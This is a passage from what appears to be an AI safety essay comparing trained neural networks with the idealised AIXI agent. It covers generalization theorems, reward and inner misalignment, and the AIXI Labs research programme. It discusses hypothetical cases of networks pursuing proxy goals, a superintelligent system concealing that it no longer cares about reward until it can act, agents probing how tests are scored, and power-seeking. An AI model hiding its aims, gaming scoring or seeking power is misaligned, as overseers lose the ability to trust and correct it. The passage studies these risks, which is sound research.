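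Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of 256 symbols and also tested them on sequences of 1,024. At the longer length, the transformers failed and the LSTMs performed best. An exact Bayes mixture doesn't fail on longer sequences, so a network can agree with it almost perfectly on familiar lengths and still be using a different method. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

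### The argument that good predictors must converge

The experiments leave a gap that Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, try to narrow with an argument. Take a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, and suppose it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and they split evenly over the 19 possible answers for 0. Most people would guess 0. But the data alone don't favour that guess over 9, which is what

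$$f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)\pmod{19}$$

gives. Learning from earlier problems doesn't help, since the step from old problems to the next one has the same gap. Any learner that beats chance must begin with a bias that it didn't get from data.

Their proposal is a bias towards whatever is easy to reach with the information already to hand. *Hamlet* is a long string, but a computer with an internet connection can fetch it with one short command. Let $q$ be everything the learner can look up, and let $M^q$ be Solomonoff's predictor with access to $q$. For any rival predictor with program $p$, and any data $x$, they prove that

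$$\text{loss of }M^q-\text{loss of the rival}\ \le\ \text{information in }p\text{ about }x\text{ that is not in }q,$$

up to a constant. A rival can do much better only if someone has written part of the answer into it. If AI systems keep getting better at predicting everything, this is a plausible thing for them to get closer to.

I find nothing in the theorem, though, that says ordinary training gets there.

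Ebtekar and colleagues call their evidence about neural networks preliminary, and say it remains to be seen whether the bias that Buzaglo and colleagues found extends to all short programs. The constant also matters, because a dogmatic prior barely worsens an agent's predictions. Even a network that came very close to this ideal could therefore be dogmatic.

### Why the rare hypotheses stay out of reach

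These results all concern average performance, but several safety proofs depend on hypotheses that hardly affect the average. The pessimistic agent respects precedent because it gives some weight, perhaps $2^{-30}$, to a world in which a new event $E$ leads to zero reward forever. A function with that probability would have about a 9 per cent chance of appearing at least once among Mingard and colleagues' 100 million random networks. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on 64 million sequences, and a program with that weight would have about a 6 per cent chance of generating any of them. The chance that it would generate any of their 6,000 test sequences is about 1 in 180,000.

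More data from before $E$ wouldn't help, because the network's predictions about what follows $E$ depend on how it extrapolates, as with the 0 and the 9. A language model may well predict trouble after a reckless new step, since people write about such things. But the probability it assigns to trouble would come from its training text, and no theorem guarantees a minimum for that probability.

Compression may remove this kind of knowledge first. When Lotfi and colleagues compressed models, the models lost memorised facts sooner than the ability to continue structured patterns. A warning about one particular event might be more like a memorised fact than a pattern, though nobody has tested this.

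### Whether reward becomes the network's aim

AIXI maximises reward by definition. In a network, reward enters through the training algorithm. In the simplest version, after the network with weights $\phi$ takes action $a$ following history $h$ and earns $R$, the algorithm makes the change

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\eta\,R\,\nabla_{\phi}\ln\pi_{\phi}(a\mid h),$$

with a small step size $\eta$. A high reward makes the action more likely next time. The network needn't receive $R$ as an input, or represent it at all.

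Alex Turner is known for the slogan "reward is not the optimization target". As *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* summarises the objection, reward shapes a network's behaviour without necessarily becoming what the network pursues. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for returning to its dock, and the dock stands under a green lamp in every training room. A robot that aims for reward, one that aims for the dock and one that aims for green light all act alike, so they all get the same updates. If someone later moves the lamp, the robot that aims for green light will follow it instead of returning to the dock. People call this mismatch between the reward and the learned goal inner misalignment.

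This problem differs from the one with the camera, because AIXI always pursues reward even when it is unsure where the reward comes from. The robot that aims for green light has no use for a card with a 1 on it, so the argument about tampering doesn't apply to it. The safeguards don't work on it either, because they rely on the agent avoiding a loss of reward. BoMAI keeps the door shut because opening it ends the episode's reward, and the pessimistic agent avoids new events because it assumes it would earn nothing afterwards. The robot could still have reasons to seek power, since Turner's theorem covers many goals besides reward.

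One commenter on the post objects that AIXI is blind to all this, because its definition assumes that designers can install whatever goal they like. Cole Wyeth, who wrote the post, answers that AIXI does have to learn how its reward arises. A malign hypothesis with too much weight could leave it with a deranged belief about that, and the resulting behaviour might look much like a wrong goal. Wyeth accepts that trained networks raise a further doubt, which is whether they reliably try to maximise reward in the first place, and describes three ways they might stop:

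- After deployment, reward no longer changes the weights as it did in training, and whatever the network was pursuing stops making sense.
- A network that becomes superintelligent reflects on itself and stops caring about reward, but goes on collecting it until it has a chance to act.
- The network only ever pursued a good proxy for reward, and the proxy fails when the year changes or someone writes a very strange prompt.

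Discussions with Michael Cohen have made Wyeth less worried about the last two, especially the proxy. Developers reward a capable network almost only for success, across an enormous range of tasks, so a new date that could scramble its goal would presumably scramble its abilities too. Wyeth also expects future networks to keep learning while they work, with many updates during a task, and perhaps to see their rewards directly, which would make them much more like AIXI. Cohen also doubts that inner misalignment is a likely problem for highly advanced agents, though he says that people first conceived of it within the AIXI framework.

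The comparison with abilities is weaker than it seems. The robot needs to avoid walls whatever it is aiming for, so every room trains that skill. But the lamp and the dock were together in every training room, so the robot can cross a new room perfectly and still go to the wrong place. Variety in training helps. If each task has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the difference, the chance that none of 1,000 independent tasks exposes it is about 1 in 23,000, but if the difference appears only after something that has never happened, no number of tasks will expose it. A bias towards simplicity would make the robot less likely to learn an aim with an odd exception for next year, but it could also make the robot more likely to pursue green light than a complicated reward. Wyeth remains unsure, and warns against proceeding as if there were no problem.

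Observing working systems can settle only part of this question. If agents taking a test kept trying to find out how it is scored, that would be evidence against the idea that trained networks never concern themselves with scoring. It wouldn't establish that a high score was their final aim, because knowing the scoring rule also helps an agent that wants to finish its assignment, or one that wants to look good until it can pursue something else. Telling these aims apart would require cases where a high score conflicts with each of the others.

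### The AIXI Labs programme

AIXI Labs, where Ebtekar and Wyeth work, is betting that the resemblance is close enough to be useful. It plans to study risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI, then implement and test the promising safeguards in agents built from language models. It also wants to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence would be dangerous. It does not propose training language models to be more like AIXI, and would rather advise against it.

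Each part of a cautious AIXI variant needs a counterpart in a real system. Wyeth suggests several counterparts in a post, but acknowledges that some would require a scientific breakthrough.

| Part of the idealised agent | Possible counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes mixture | A pretrained network's predictions | A list of hypotheses with weights |
| Planner | A policy trained with reward | An explicit plan that people could inspect |
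| Reward as the goal | Training that reliably makes reward the aim | A way to check that it has worked |
| Short planning horizon | Training on short-term feedback only | Assurance that no longer-term aim arises anyway |
| Pessimism | Detecting unfamiliar inputs, perhaps with several expert models | A model that predicts the disaster |

Wyeth hopes to transfer only guarantees that survive changes by a constant factor, and thinks such factors would probably ruin any attempt to give an AI exactly the right values. Wyeth therefore aims for a system that does limited damage while it keeps asking people what they want. But constants also matter for the cautious agents, because the precedent theorem can require $1-\beta$ to be a million times smaller when a program is 20 bits longer.

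Critics of the programme have raised several points besides the complaint that AIXI ignores what reward is a signal for. One asks what AIXI Labs would do if it discovered how to make such ruthless agents more capable. AIXI Labs concedes that the worry has some basis, since people who had thought about AIXI helped build leading AI companies, but replies that engineers usually find new capabilities before theorists explain them. Another critic points out that every real system has to decide in finite time, so the work will eventually have to deal with approximations. A third suggests starting with one now, by having a language model propose actions and write candidate reward programs for a small AIXI-like planner. This agent would be far from superintelligent, but it might be enough to test the safety properties in question.

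AIXI Labs answers that it would gladly study efficient algorithms with proofs for environments with traps, if any existed. It thinks practical safeguards will succeed only if superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy.
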